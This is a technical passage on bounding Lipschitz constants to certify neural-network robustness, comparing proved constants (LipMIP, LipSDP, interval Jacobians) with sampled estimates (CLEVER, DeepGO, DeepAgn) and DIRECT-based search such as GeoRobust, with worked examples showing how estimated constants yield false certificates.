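Suppose the margin changes by at most 3 per radian of rotation and 0.05 per pixel of shift, and the box allows 0.1 radians and 2 pixels either way. The coordinate formula subtracts 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 from the central margin. The simpler formula uses the single constant 3 + 0.05 = 3.05 and the maximum-norm radius 2, so it subtracts 3.05 × 2 = 6.1.

For a classifier, we should subtract the rival class's last-layer weights from the correct class's before computing the constant. The constant then applies to the difference between the two scores, and anything the scores share cancels.

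### Exact constants

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions with flat sides, and on each region the network is a linear function plus a constant. Its exact Lipschitz constant on a box is the largest norm of these linear functions' matrices, taken over the regions that have an interior in the box. Computing it exactly is difficult because there are many regions, and the problem is NP-hard.

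LipMIP, by Jordan and Dimakis (2020), represents the on/off states by integer variables and searches over them with a mixed-integer solver. It works with norms that linear constraints can describe, such as the maximum norm and the sum of absolute values. LipBaB, by Bhowmick and colleagues (2021), uses branch and bound and works with every p-norm, including those two and the Euclidean norm. Both methods require ReLU activations. Splittgerber extends LipBaB to any continuous piecewise linear network, including those with leaky ReLU, GroupSort or max-pooling.

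ExLipBaB, Splittgerber's algorithm, keeps a list of input regions with an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant in each. It repeatedly divides the region with the highest upper bound according to the state of an undecided neuron. Once every neuron in a region has a fixed state, a single matrix norm gives the exact constant there. The algorithm discards any region whose upper bound is below the largest constant already found. To get a starting value for that comparison, Splittgerber evaluates the Jacobian at a few random inputs, because the Jacobian's norm at any point where the network is differentiable is a lower bound on the constant.

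For v, the interval Jacobian gives an upper bound of 3, and the derivative at x = 0.3 gives a lower bound of 2. Splitting on the first neuron divides the inputs at 0.6. Only the first neuron is on to the left of 0.6, where the slope is −2, and only the second is on to the right, where the slope is −1. The upper bound falls to 2, which matches the lower bound, so the search ends. The running time is exponential in the worst case, but if the user stops early, the current upper bound is still a proved constant.

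The table compares the results for the two example networks. The last column gives the lower bound on w that the sawtooth search reaches after three evaluations, using the constant in the second column.

| Method | Constant for w | Constant for v | Lower bound on w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm product | 3.16 | 3.16 | −0.18 |
| Xu and Sivaranjani's formula, whole input space | 2.35 | 3.08 | 0.05 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per layer | 2.08 | 3.08 | 0.13 |
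| LipSDP, one multiplier per neuron | 2 | 3 | 0.15 |
| Interval Jacobian on [0, 1] | 2 | 3 | 0.15 |
| Exact | 2 | 2 | 0.15 |

For w, the formula is tight enough to certify the interval in three evaluations. Whether a tighter constant is worth the work depends on how long each evaluation takes and how many boxes the search would otherwise split.

### Recomputing the constant on each box

A search that divides the input set into boxes can compute a new proved constant for each box. Smaller boxes leave fewer neurons undecided, so the constants tend to fall as the search proceeds. The lower bound remains valid as long as each constant holds throughout its box and the search uses it only there. The line segment from the centre of a box to any other point in it stays inside the box, so the single-evaluation certificate requires a bound on the slope only within that box.

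In the sawtooth search, each interval between neighbouring trial points can have its own constant. The first three evaluations of w are at 0, 1 and 0.7, as before. On the interval from 0.7 to 1, the first neuron is off and the second is on, so the constant is 1. The tooth there has depth

(0.3 + 0.6)/2 − 1·0.3/2 = 0.3,

which is the true minimum on that interval. With the global constant of 2, its depth was only 0.15. The left interval still has constant 2 and depth 0.15, so the overall bound does not improve yet, but the search never has to return to the right one. The next trial, at 0.625, raises the bound to 0.1875, and the fifth evaluation, at 0.60625, raises it to 0.196875. With a fixed constant, the search needed seven evaluations to get that far.

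If the new calculation gives half of a box a larger constant than the whole box had, the search can keep the whole box's constant. This increase can happen with methods that choose new multipliers or linear bounds on each box, but not with plain interval arithmetic in exact numbers, where smaller input intervals never produce wider output intervals. For one output, the interval calculation takes roughly as much computation as a few gradient calculations, so it is practical to repeat on every box. A semidefinite program takes much more computation and may be worth solving only once, or only on the boxes that remain difficult.

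Some boxes need no constant if the network uses ReLU. Gründler and colleagues use the fact that the inputs with a given on/off pattern form a convex set. If all the corners of a box have the same pattern, so does the whole box, and every score is linear on it. The margin is the smallest of several linear functions, so its minimum over the box is at a corner. With four geometric parameters, such a box has 16 corners, so 16 evaluations give the exact minimum.

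### Refining boxes by a Hölder estimate

Gründler and colleagues developed these tools for a different problem, bounding function-space norms. These norms measure a function's size over a whole region by integrating a power of its values, and sometimes of its derivatives. They matter when a network approximates the solution of a differential equation, because the user needs a guaranteed limit on the total error.

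The AdaQuad algorithm uses interval arithmetic to bound the integrand above and below on every box. Each box contributes to the uncertainty the difference between its two bounds times its volume. AdaQuad divides only the boxes with the largest contributions, taking just enough of them to account for a chosen fraction θ of the total.

A Hölder estimate determines how finely to divide them. Suppose the interval bounds on a box whose longest side is s are never more than C·sᵃ apart, and on the current box they are D apart. To reduce this width to ρD or less, where ρ is a chosen fraction, it is enough to cut the box into pieces with sides no longer than

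(ρD/C)^(1/a).

With D = 0.8, C = 4 and ρ = 1/2, the sides can be 0.1 long if a = 1, but only 0.01 if a = 1/2. Each round multiplies the total uncertainty by at most 1 − θ(1 − ρ), so if θ = ρ = 1/2, the uncertainty falls by at least a quarter each round.

Gründler and colleagues propose using the local Lipschitz constant from the interval Jacobian as C in practice, with a = 1. This weakens the guarantee of progress, because the Jacobian's constant limits the network's true range, while the rule needs a limit on the width of the interval bounds, which can be larger. For example, ReLU(x + 10) − ReLU(x + 10) is always zero, and its interval Jacobian near x = 0 is zero too, but plain interval arithmetic treats the two terms as unrelated and returns a range twice as wide as the input interval. The bounds on the integral remain valid because they are calculated separately on each new piece, but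 the width may not shrink by the promised factor.

The AdaQuad experiments used functions of one and two inputs, and networks with either three hidden layers of 32 neurons or one of 200. The one-dimensional results were averaged over 100 random initialisations, both before and after training the networks to fit a narrow peak. Once the boxes were small enough to resolve the peak, the gap between the upper and lower bounds shrank by a roughly constant factor per round. For norms that include derivatives, the initial gap was about ten times as large for the trained deep networks as for the trained wide ones. In two dimensions, with a function equal to 1 on a disc and 0 farther out, the algorithm concentrated its boxes on the ring where the function changes.

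Gründler and colleagues used the Hölder rule only for integrals of the function's values. For derivatives, they halved every side of a selected box, because available Lipschitz estimates are often so conservative that the rule would create too many pieces. A search for a minimum involves the same choice but needs less refinement, because it can ignore any box whose lower bound is already above zero, while an integral depends on every box.

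### Rounding errors

Rounding can also make a computed constant too small. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and computes the norm product for w. It rounds √2 to 1.41, √5 to 2.24, and their product to 3.16, which is slightly below the exact product, 3.1623. The computed value is still a valid bound for w, whose true constant is 2, but when the bound is tight, an error in this direction makes K invalid.

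Outward rounding prevents this. Each number becomes an interval, and after every operation the program rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the exact result stays inside. On the three-digit machine, the upper ends are 1.42 for √2 and 2.24 for √5, and their product, 3.1808, rounds up to 3.19. Standard floating-point arithmetic supports both rounding directions, and the rounding usually loosens the result very little compared with the looseness already in the bounds. The program must treat the network evaluations and the final subtraction the same way, since a value of h(c) that is slightly too high can also produce a false lower bound.

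Iterative algorithms need a further check because they stop before reaching the exact answer. Power iteration, the usual way to compute a spectral norm, approaches it from below, so stopping early gives a number that is too small. The square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries is a safe substitute because it is never less than the spectral norm.

Semidefinite solvers can also return multipliers that slightly violate the matrix condition. Xu and Sivaranjani test the condition after each solve. If it fails, they try a simpler variant, and use their formula as a last resort. For a strict proof, the test must allow for rounding. If the smallest computed eigenvalue is 10⁻⁹ and the possible error is 10⁻⁸, the matrix may still have a negative eigenvalue, and the constant remains unproved until a slightly larger K passes the test by more than the possible error.

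## Constants estimated from samples and refined during the search

Proving a constant K requires the network's weights, which some users cannot see, and the proved value may be so much larger than the true one that the search becomes too slow. The usual alternative is to estimate K from the evaluations the search has already made. This works on any network and often avoids most of the evaluations that a proved constant would require, but the search no longer returns a certified lower bound.

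### The slope rule

Suppose the search has evaluated w at several points of an interval. Lera and Sergeyev estimate the constant as follows:

1. For each pair of neighbouring trial points, divide the difference in value by the distance between them.
2. Take the largest of these slopes, S.
3. Set K = r · max(S, ξ).

The reliability parameter r must be greater than 1. The tiny constant ξ (10⁻⁸ in the reported tests) keeps K above zero when all the values are equal. After each evaluation, the search recomputes K and the depth of every tooth. Slopes between more distant trial points would not change K, because each is a weighted average of the slopes between neighbouring points along the way.

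The factor also keeps the search from evaluating the same point twice. With r = 1, the tip on the steepest interval would fall exactly on the endpoint with the lower value, which the search has already evaluated. With r = 1.2, every tip is at least a twelfth of the interval's width from both endpoints.

Ruan and colleagues use this rule in DeepGO, where they write the factor as η. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* applies the same rule to networks whose weights are hidden. GeoRobust, a verifier for geometric perturbations, also uses estimated constants.

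### A false certificate

Take the earlier example again,

w(x) = 0.2 + 2·ReLU(0.6 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.6),

and suppose we want to prove that the output stays above 0.3 on the interval from 0 to 1. This is false, since w is 0.2 at x = 0.6. The values at the ends are 1.4 and 0.6, so S = 0.8. With r = 1.2, K is 0.96, and the tooth between the ends reaches down to 1.0 − 0.48 = 0.52. A search that stops at its first verdict therefore "proves" the false claim after two evaluations.

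If the search carries on instead, it proceeds like this.

| Evaluations so far | Latest trial point | Value there | Steepest slope | K | Claimed lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 and 1 | 1.4 and 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.917 | 0.517 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.408 |
| 4 | 0.826 | 0.426 | 1.178 | 1.414 | 0.329 |
| 5 | 0.758 | 0.358 | 1.376 | 1.651 | 0.253 |
| 6 | 0.694 | 0.294 | 1.592 | 1.911 | 0.184 |
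| 7 | 0.637 | 0.237 | 1.828 | 2.193 | 0.120 |

The bound falls at every step, which cannot happen with a valid constant. The third evaluation returns 0.517, which refutes the first bound of 0.52. The sixth finds a counterexample to the property. After seven evaluations K exceeds the true constant of 2, so the bound of 0.12 is valid, but the user cannot know this from the seven values. The earlier bound of 0.184 was also true, but only by luck, because K was still too small to guarantee it.

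A factor of 2.5 would have given K = 2 from the start, but we know this is enough only because we know the true constant. The same factor would be too small for a function with a steeper stretch that the samples missed.

### Local estimates and many constants at once

With one global estimate of the constant, a single steep region raises the estimate and so lowers the bound on every interval. The search then spends evaluations on wide, flat intervals that don't contain the minimum.

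Lera and Sergeyev's "local tuning" gives each interval its own constant, equal to r times the larger of two numbers. The first is the steepest slope on the interval and its immediate neighbours. The second is S times the interval's width divided by the width of the widest interval. On the widest interval the second number equals S, so the estimate there is as large as the global one. On a narrow interval the second number is small, so the nearby slopes determine the constant. In the example, after seven evaluations, the constant on the rightmost interval falls from 2.19 to 1.2. This makes the interval's tooth shallower, so the search is less likely to place its next trial there.

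Local tuning can greatly reduce the number of evaluations. On 20 one-dimensional test functions, with r = 1.1, Lera and Sergeyev needed on average 315 evaluations with the exact constant, 242 with a global estimate and 65 with local tuning. At a stricter accuracy, the averages were 2,919, 2,372 and 96. *Local tuning and partition strategies for diagonal GO methods* reports a similar effect on boxes, where one test problem took 4,384 trials with a global estimate and 1,286 with local tuning.

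Every method found every global minimum in the one-dimensional tests. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Lera and Sergeyev chose r by raising it from 1.1 in steps of 0.1 until the methods succeeded on all the functions in a series, which requires knowing the right answers. The tests also don't show that the lower bounds were valid throughout, since a search can find the minimum even if its bound was above that minimum at an earlier step. *Deterministic approaches for solving practical black-box global optimization problems* (2015) warns that unjustified use of local information can cause a search to miss the global solution.

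DIRECT, a method published in 1993, considers all possible constants instead of choosing one. It evaluates the function at the centre of each interval, so a constant K would give the interval a lower bound equal to that value minus K times half the interval's width. DIRECT splits every interval that has the lowest bound for at least one K between zero and infinity.

Suppose we cut the interval from 0 to 1 into thirds, and the middle third into thirds again. For w, two of the five intervals can have the lowest lower bound, depending on the constant K. The interval from 5/9 to 2/3 has central value 0.211 and half-width 1/18, and the interval from 2/3 to 1 has central value 0.433 and half-width 1/6. Their bounds are equal at K = 2. The smaller interval has the lowest bound when K is below 2, and the larger one does when K is above 2. DIRECT splits both, so it doesn't require the right constant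 in advance.

DIRECT gives no lower bound, because letting K grow without limit sends every bound to minus infinity. *Deterministic global optimization using space-filling curves* (Lera and Sergeyev, 2015) extends the method to Hölder functions, which matter for verifiers such as H²V that search along a space-filling curve. When the exponent is below 1, the bounds for two intervals, plotted against half-width, are curves that can cross in ways that complicate DIRECT's selection. Plotting them against the half-width raised to that exponent makes them straight lines again, and the selection works as before.

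A sound verifier can still use an estimated constant to choose trial points, as long as it computes the bound with a proved constant. A cone with a proved constant is valid however its trial point was chosen. With the proved constant 2, the seven evaluations in the table certify a lower bound of 0.18, and the five DIRECT evaluations certify 0.1.

### Why sampled values alone prove nothing

No rule that uses only sampled values can give a proof, so the slope rule would not give one even with a factor larger than 1.2.

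- After finitely many evaluations, some small region of the input set contains no trial point.
- A few ReLUs can make a function that is zero outside that region and as large as we like at its centre. With one input, s·ReLU(δ − |x − c|) is a spike of height sδ and width 2δ centred at c, and |t| is just ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), so the spike takes three ReLUs. With d inputs, adding up the distances in each coordinate gives a similar spike with 2d + 1 ReLUs.
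- Subtracting the spike from the original network gives another network, with the same value at every trial point and a minimum below zero.
- A deterministic search that receives the same values chooses the same trial points and gives the same answer for both networks. If it certifies the first, it also certifies the second, which is unsafe.

For example, subtracting 100·ReLU(0.01 − |x − 0.3|) from w changes it only between 0.29 and 0.31, and lowers its value at 0.3 from 0.8 to −0.2. None of the trial points in the table lies in that interval, so the table applies to the new function too. Random trial points don't help much, because we can make the spike narrow enough that they miss it with probability as close to 1 as we like.

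A proved constant rules out such a dip. If the slope cannot exceed 2, the output can fall from 0.8 to zero only over a distance of at least 0.4, and trial points spaced closely enough would reveal the drop.

Ordinary training may well not produce spikes like this in most networks, but for any given network that is an assumption the samples cannot confirm. Deliberate training can produce very narrow dips, as the planted counterexamples of Zhou and colleagues show.

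### The appeal to the limit

Ruan and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that the steepest sampled slope approaches the true constant as the search continues. Multiplied by a factor above 1, that slope must eventually exceed the true constant, so updating K does not harm convergence.

The argument requires trial points close to the steepest part of the function, but the search does not necessarily place any there. When w has the dip at 0.3, the eighth evaluation, at 0.583, gives a slope of 2 and raises K to 2.4. The ninth, at 0.535, leaves a tooth between 0 and 0.535 with its lowest point at 0.223. The search never returns to that interval, because there is always a lower tooth near x = 0.6. The sampled values all agree with w without the dip, for which 2.4 is a valid constant, so the tooth near 0.6 always reaches 0.2 or lower. However long the search runs, K stays at 2.4 although the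 true constant is 102, and the claimed minimum approaches 0.2 although the true minimum is −0.2.

The method's trial points normally do not fill the interval, as a theorem of Lera and Sergeyev implies. They prove that the function has the same value at every point where trial points accumulate. If the trial points filled the interval, they would accumulate everywhere, and the function would have to be constant. The density that the limit argument needs is therefore impossible for any nonconstant function.

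Even a guarantee that K is eventually large enough would not be sufficient, because verifiers stop after finitely many steps and the guarantee does not specify when K becomes valid. In the false certificate above, the wrong verdict came after two evaluations, but K became valid only after seven. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* claims "provable guarantees" for a tool that needs only the network's outputs, with bounds that strictly improve as the computation proceeds. These examples contradict both claims, because the lower bound in the table decreases at every step and black-box values cannot prove a bound at any finite step.

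Convergence theorems for estimated constants are conditional. The standard one, which goes back to Strongin and Sergeyev, assumes that, from some step onwards, the estimate on the interval containing a global minimiser is at least the true local constant there. The trial points then accumulate at the global minimisers and nowhere else, because the lower bound on that interval is at or below the minimum and so the search can't abandon the interval. For the same reason, the claimed overall lower bound is valid from that step onwards, even if the estimates elsewhere are wrong.

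A user cannot check this condition without knowing where the minimiser is and how steep the function is around it. Lera and Sergeyev also prove that every Lipschitz function has a value r* such that every larger factor satisfies the condition, but the proof gives no usable way to find r*. One value that always works is the true constant divided by ξ, which is 200 million for w, but calculating it requires knowing the true constant, which is already a valid K. *A deterministic global optimization using smooth diagonal auxiliary functions* (2015) proves a similar result for a method that uses gradients, and notes that a lower factor speeds up the search but makes convergence to a wrong point more likely.

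### CLEVER and its critics

If the weights are available, gradients are more informative than slopes between distant points. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use gradients to compute a robustness score called CLEVER, which builds on the single-evaluation certificate. If the correct class leads a rival by g, and that lead has local Lipschitz constant L within radius R, the certified radius is the smaller of g/L and R.

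CLEVER then estimates L:

1. Draw several batches of random points from the ball of radius R around the input.
2. Compute the length of the gradient at each point, and keep the largest in each batch.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima.
4. Use the upper end of the fitted distribution as L.

The third step uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Under suitable conditions, the maxima of large batches approach one of a few standard distributions, of which only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper limit. The estimate can therefore be larger than any sampled gradient without the user having to choose a factor r.

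On a seven-layer image classifier, with the runner-up class as the target, the average score was 0.024, and a strong attack needed an average change of 0.101. The scores look plausible as lower bounds because their average is below the attack's. But the smallest change that would succeed can also be below the attack's, so it could still be smaller than the score, in which case the score would not be a valid lower bound.

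Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary network, rounding each input value to one of, say, 255 levels. The gradient is then zero at almost every point, so CLEVER samples only zeros, estimates a Lipschitz constant of zero and gives the highest possible score, although the network is as easy to fool as before.

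A staircase function has no Lipschitz constant because it jumps, and CLEVER is meant only for functions that have one. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep, narrow ramp. If the ramps take up a millionth of a one-input network's input range, 20,000 randomly sampled gradients have about a 2% chance of including one from a ramp, so the user will usually get a good score with no warning. He adds that numerical rounding can have the same effect, for example when a sigmoid unit is so saturated that its gradient rounds to zero.

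Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is for designers, who know how their network processes its input and can therefore work around the staircase. Since rounding barely changes the input, they compute the network's gradient at the rounded input and treat the rounding step as if it had slope 1. They tested this on a 121-layer image classifier with 100 images. With the runner-up class as target, the average score fell from 0.142 to 0.102 when they reduced the colour depth and to 0.115 when they added JPEG compression, so the masked gradients no longer inflated it.

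That handles the staircase if somebody knows it is there, but it does not answer the objection about bounds. The adjusted score describes the network behind the staircase, while the deployed system still jumps and has no finite constant for the certificate to use. Nothing identifies a steep, narrow region that arises in training. If the dip in w were 0.0000002 wide, 20,000 random gradients would miss it with probability 99.6%. If they all missed it, every sampled gradient would be 1 or 2 in size, and no fitted curve could recover a constant of ten million from them. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) sides with Goodfellow and says the approach has a soundness problem.

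CLEVER gives no confidence level for its score. It relies on extreme value theory, which describes what happens as batches grow, under assumptions about how gradient norms are distributed near their maximum. A rare steep region violates these assumptions in a finite sample.

### What sampling can guarantee

Some results do attach probabilities to a sampled constant. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) considers slopes between n uniformly random points with d inputs. Under its assumptions, the probability that no pair of points gives a good estimate is at most

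3·exp(−nκδ^(2d−1)),

where δ sets the allowed error and κ is a constant that depends on d. With four inputs and δ = 0.1, the power of δ is one ten-millionth, so n must be in the region of ten million divided by κ before the bound is of any use. The proof also needs two samples near the steepest point, on roughly opposite sides of it, in a neighbourhood where the gradient hardly changes. A narrow dip shrinks that neighbourhood, and the user doesn't know its size.

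*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) also finds that the constant gets harder to estimate as the number of input dimensions grows, whatever the function. Random points in a high-dimensional cube are far apart, and a slope measured over a long distance averages out the steep parts. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, studies noisy simulations and notes that the data cannot give an upper bound on the constant unless every input has been sampled, because the constant is a maximum over all inputs. The data can give a lower confidence bound, which Keslin proves approaches the true constant as more inputs are sampled.

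*Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) uses earlier samples to decide where to sample next. A modulus of continuity is a general measure of how fast a function can change, and the Lipschitz constant is the main example. The algorithm divides the input set into regions and samples next from the region with the highest score. The score is the largest gradient found there so far, plus a bonus for regions with few samples or widely varying gradients. From time to time the algorithm splits the highest-scoring region in two. The estimate approaches the true constant as the number of samples grows but never exceeds it, whereas a certificate needs an upper bound on the constant.

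They compared the estimates with exact constants on networks that distinguish a handwritten 1 from a 7. For a network with one hidden layer of eight neurons, the estimate from 5,000 samples was within 0.007% of the exact value. For two hidden layers of 20 neurons, the exact constant was 349.7. With 150,000 samples, the best of five runs gave 277.2 for uniform sampling and 290.1 for the adaptive algorithm, which are 21% and 17% too low. Multiplying by a reliability factor of 1.2 would still have left both estimates too small. The adaptive algorithm took 45 seconds, while the exact method, LipMIP, took six seconds.

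The largest gradient found by sampling is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant. Comparing it with a proved upper bound shows how much a tighter proof could lower that upper bound. For a network with five hidden layers of eight neurons, sampling gave a lower bound of 94.1 and LipSDP proved an upper bound of 429.1. Nazarov and colleagues describe the LipSDP value as at least 356% too high, but it is at most 356% too high, because the true constant may be larger than the sampled value.

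## Searching several dimensions by nesting and by dividing boxes

With several inputs, finding the lowest point of the sawtooth soon takes too long. DeepGO avoids this by nesting one-dimensional searches. GeoRobust, a later tool by some of the same researchers, divides the input set into boxes and selects among them without needing a Lipschitz constant.

### Nested search

Let g(x, y) be a margin with two inputs. For each x, let φ(x) be the lowest value of g over all y:

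φ(x) = min over y of g(x, y).

If φ(x) is the minimum of g(x, y) over y, then the minimum of φ is the minimum of g, and a one-dimensional search over x will find it. Each evaluation of φ requires another one-dimensional search, over y with x fixed. Each additional input adds a level of nesting, and only the innermost search evaluates the network. Ruan and colleagues use the sawtooth method at every level in DeepGO.

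The outer search needs a constant for φ, and any K that limits how fast g changes with x will do. If y′ is the best y at x′, then

φ(x) ≤ g(x, y′) ≤ g(x′, y′) + K|x − x′| = φ(x′) + K|x − x′|,

and the same argument works with x and x′ swapped.

As an example, we can add a second input to the earlier function w:

g(x, y) = w(x) + 2|y − x|, with x and y between 0 and 1.

The best y is always x, so φ equals w. The slope of g reaches 4 in the x direction and 2 in the y direction. With these constants, each inner search finishes after at most three evaluations, because the cones from the two ends of the y interval meet at y = x. The outer search makes the same seven trials as the earlier search on w with K = 4. Proving that g is positive takes 19 evaluations, two at each end of the x interval and three at each of the five points between. Since φ is never steeper than 2, three outer trials and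 seven evaluations would have been enough, but we can't deduce this from the limits on the slope of g.

The number of trials multiplies across levels. With ten trials per level, searching over four geometric parameters takes 10,000 evaluations, and searching over eight free pixels takes 100 million. In the basic scheme, each inner search must also finish before the outer search can continue, even at an x where φ is obviously high. Ruan and colleagues describe an adaptive version that keeps all the inner searches open and makes the next trial in the most promising one.

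### Errors from the inner searches

An inner search normally stops with a small gap δ left, so the lowest value it found may be up to δ above the true φ(x). The outer cone from that value, and therefore the outer sawtooth, may then be too high by up to δ. Ruan and colleagues prove that subtracting δ makes the outer bound valid again, and that an outer search with tolerance ε ends within ε + δ of the true minimum.

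These errors add up over several levels. With four parameters and a gap of 0.02 at each of the three inner levels, the outermost sawtooth may be 0.06 too high. An outer bound of 0.07 therefore proves that the margin is at least 0.01, but a bound of 0.05 is too small to prove that the margin is positive. If each inner search returns its lower bound instead of the lowest value it found, every outer cone starts at or below φ, so the outer bound needs no correction.

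All this assumes that the inner searches use a valid K. If they estimate K with the slope rule, the error can be much larger than δ. For example, at x = 0.5, g is 1.4 at both ends of the y interval, so the steepest sampled slope is zero and the estimated constant is almost zero. The inner search stops after two evaluations with almost no gap and returns 1.4, although φ(0.5) is 0.4.

A separate problem is that DeepGO's definition of its output does not guarantee a lower bound. Ruan and colleagues define the result as an interval from l to u, computed to a tolerance ε. As printed, the definition requires l to be no lower than the true minimum minus ε, but sets no limit on how high it can be. If the minimum margin is −0.1, a reported value of 0.5 satisfies the definition. A certificate needs a value at or below the true minimum, so it has to come from the sawtooth bound, which meets this requirement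 when K is valid. The definition also sets no limit on how low u can be. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* limits the error in both l and u in both directions. Even then, l can be up to ε too high, so a user who knows only that l meets this definition can call the network safe only if l exceeds ε.

### DeepGO's experiments and its successor

Ruan and colleagues compared DeepGO with SHERLOCK, which combines local search with integer programming, and Reluplex, which uses a constraint solver. They trained six networks with two inputs and one output, five of them with a single hidden layer of 100 to 1,000 neurons, and bounded each network's output over a square of side 10. DeepGO took about 5 seconds on average. On the 1,000-neuron network, DeepGO took 1.8 seconds, SHERLOCK took 7 minutes 58 seconds, and Reluplex timed out.

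The DeepGO paper compares its own times, measured on a laptop, with times copied from the SHERLOCK paper, which used a 23-core workstation. Its networks were also trained separately on the SHERLOCK paper's data, so the weights presumably differed. On average DeepGO was 36 times as fast as SHERLOCK, but two of the six networks account for almost all of that. On the other four it was between 1.4 and 4.8 times as fast. These results date from 2018 and don't show how DeepGO would compare with current verifiers such as α,β-CROWN.

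The times support the claim that the number of neurons matters little in itself. The 1,000-neuron network took less time than either 500-neuron network. A larger network makes each evaluation slower, but the number of evaluations depends on the function's shape, the constant and the number of inputs, and two inputs are the easiest case that needs nesting.

A harder test used seven convolutional networks of 5 to 19 layers that classify handwritten digits. Ruan and colleagues shrank the images to 14 by 14 pixels and chose four patches of eight pixels by hand. The eight pixels in a patch could take any value from black to white while the other 188 stayed fixed. For one image of a zero, the network's confidence in the right answer was 99.95%, and DeepGO computed a minimum of 74.36%. The confidences for all ten digits sum to 100%, so if that minimum is right, no other digit can exceed 25.64% and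 the classification is safe.

On an image of a nine, DeepGO found pixel values that reduced another network's confidence to 1.8%, and the network classified the altered image as an eight. This finding doesn't depend on K, but the reported 74.36% is proven only if K was valid.

Ruan and colleagues give constants for individual layers that can be used to prove a value of K, but their printed softmax formula uses the layer's inputs where it should use its outputs. When all the inputs are close to zero, the formula gives a constant close to zero, although each output of a two-class softmax has a slope of 1/4 there.

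DeepAgn, the tool in *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks*, keeps the nested search and the slope rule but needs only the network's outputs. The paper extends the method to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. It proves that these networks are Lipschitz continuous on bounded inputs by unrolling their loops into ordinary layers.

DeepAgn also estimates the largest safe radius around an input by binary search, trying a larger radius after each "safe" verdict and a smaller one after each "unsafe" one. On one recurrent digit classifier, its radius averaged 0.52, while an attack needed an average change of 0.84. POPQORN, which derives its bounds from the weights, certified only 0.02. DeepAgn's radius may well be closer to the true value, but unlike POPQORN's, it is not guaranteed to be safe.

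In the paper's test of different constants, DeepAgn gave a false safe radius with K = 0.1 and the correct one with values of 1 or more.

The search time also grew exponentially with the number of pixels allowed to change, so the tests varied only a few input values at a time. In an audio example, the paper gives an "exact maximum safe radius" of 0.1591 for a one-second recording represented by 8,000 numbers, but only seven of those numbers could change.

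### Dividing boxes with DIRECT

Jones, Perttunen and Stuckman (1993), in *Lipschitzian optimization without the Lipschitz constant*, introduced DIRECT, whose name is short for "dividing rectangles". Jones and Martins (2020), in *The DIRECT algorithm*, describe how it extends from intervals to boxes:

1. Evaluate the function at the centre of the whole input set, rescaled to a cube with sides of length 1.
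2. In each selected box, find the longest sides. Along each of them, evaluate two new points, a third of the side's length to either side of the centre.
3. Cut the box into thirds along those sides in turn, starting with the side whose new points include the lowest value.
4. Select the next boxes. A box qualifies if, for some positive K, its central value minus K times its radius is the lowest such number among all the boxes and is slightly below the lowest value found so far.

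DIRECT cuts each box into thirds so that the old centre is also the centre of the middle piece, and the value computed there can be reused. It orders the cuts so that the lowest new values are in the largest new boxes, which it is more likely to select again.

The value of g at the centre of the square is 0.4. The points to the left and right have values of 1.73 and 1.1, and those above and below both have 1.07. DIRECT therefore cuts along y first, which leaves the upper and lower points at the centres of two long strips. It then cuts the middle strip into three small squares. The central square has the lowest bound if K is below about 2.29, and the two long strips tie for the lowest if K is above that, so DIRECT divides all three.

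With this selection rule, DIRECT converges to the minimum of any continuous function. When K is large enough, the size of a box outweighs the value at its centre, so one of the largest boxes always qualifies. DIRECT therefore divides every box eventually, and the size of the largest remaining box shrinks towards zero. Trial points then come arbitrarily close to the minimiser, and by continuity their values come arbitrarily close to the minimum.

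The slope-rule search had no such guarantee, and on the version of w with a narrow dip to −0.2 at x = 0.3, it never returned to the interval with the dip. DIRECT finds the dip. When its pieces there reach a width of 1/243, one is centred at about 0.298, where the output is −0.03. Jones and Martins prove that any deterministic method with this guarantee for every continuous function must search everywhere, as DIRECT does, because otherwise a dip could lie in a region where the method never places a trial point.

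The guarantee does not specify how small the boxes must be before sampling their centres finds the minimum. That size depends on how fast the function changes, which continuity alone does not limit. For this function, every value DIRECT finds is positive until it reaches the point near 0.298. After any finite number of steps, it has the lowest value found so far but no certified lower bound.

DIRECT also becomes slow as the number of inputs grows. According to Jones and Martins, it usually works well with up to six variables. But for the simple function 1 + x₁ + … + x₅, the original version takes 14,492 evaluations to get within 1% of the minimum. Two changes to how it handles ties and cuts boxes reduce this to 192. DIRECT also does not detect which inputs matter. It needed 51 evaluations on a standard two-variable test function, but 839 when a third variable with no effect on the output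 was added. A search over a rotation, a scale factor and two shifts has four variables, which is within DIRECT's range, but a search over all the pixels of an image has far too many.

### GeoRobust

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies DIRECT to these four parameters. Its method, GeoRobust, changes the image, runs the classifier on it and records the margin. The paper proves that the changed image is a Lipschitz function of the parameters, because each new pixel is a weighted average of neighbouring old ones and the weights change at a limited rate. If the classifier is also Lipschitz continuous, the margin has a Lipschitz constant, but GeoRobust does not compute it.

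GeoRobust mainly changes how DIRECT selects boxes. At each size, the original DIRECT selects only boxes with the lowest central value. GeoRobust can select more because a graphics processor can evaluate a batch of images in little more time than a single image. It scores each box by the width of the range of constants for which that box would beat all the boxes of other sizes, ignoring boxes of the same size. It then selects up to α boxes of each size, highest scores first. The researchers generally used α = 2.

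GeoRobust also reports a lower value, which it calculates as

lowest margin found − S · (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/2.

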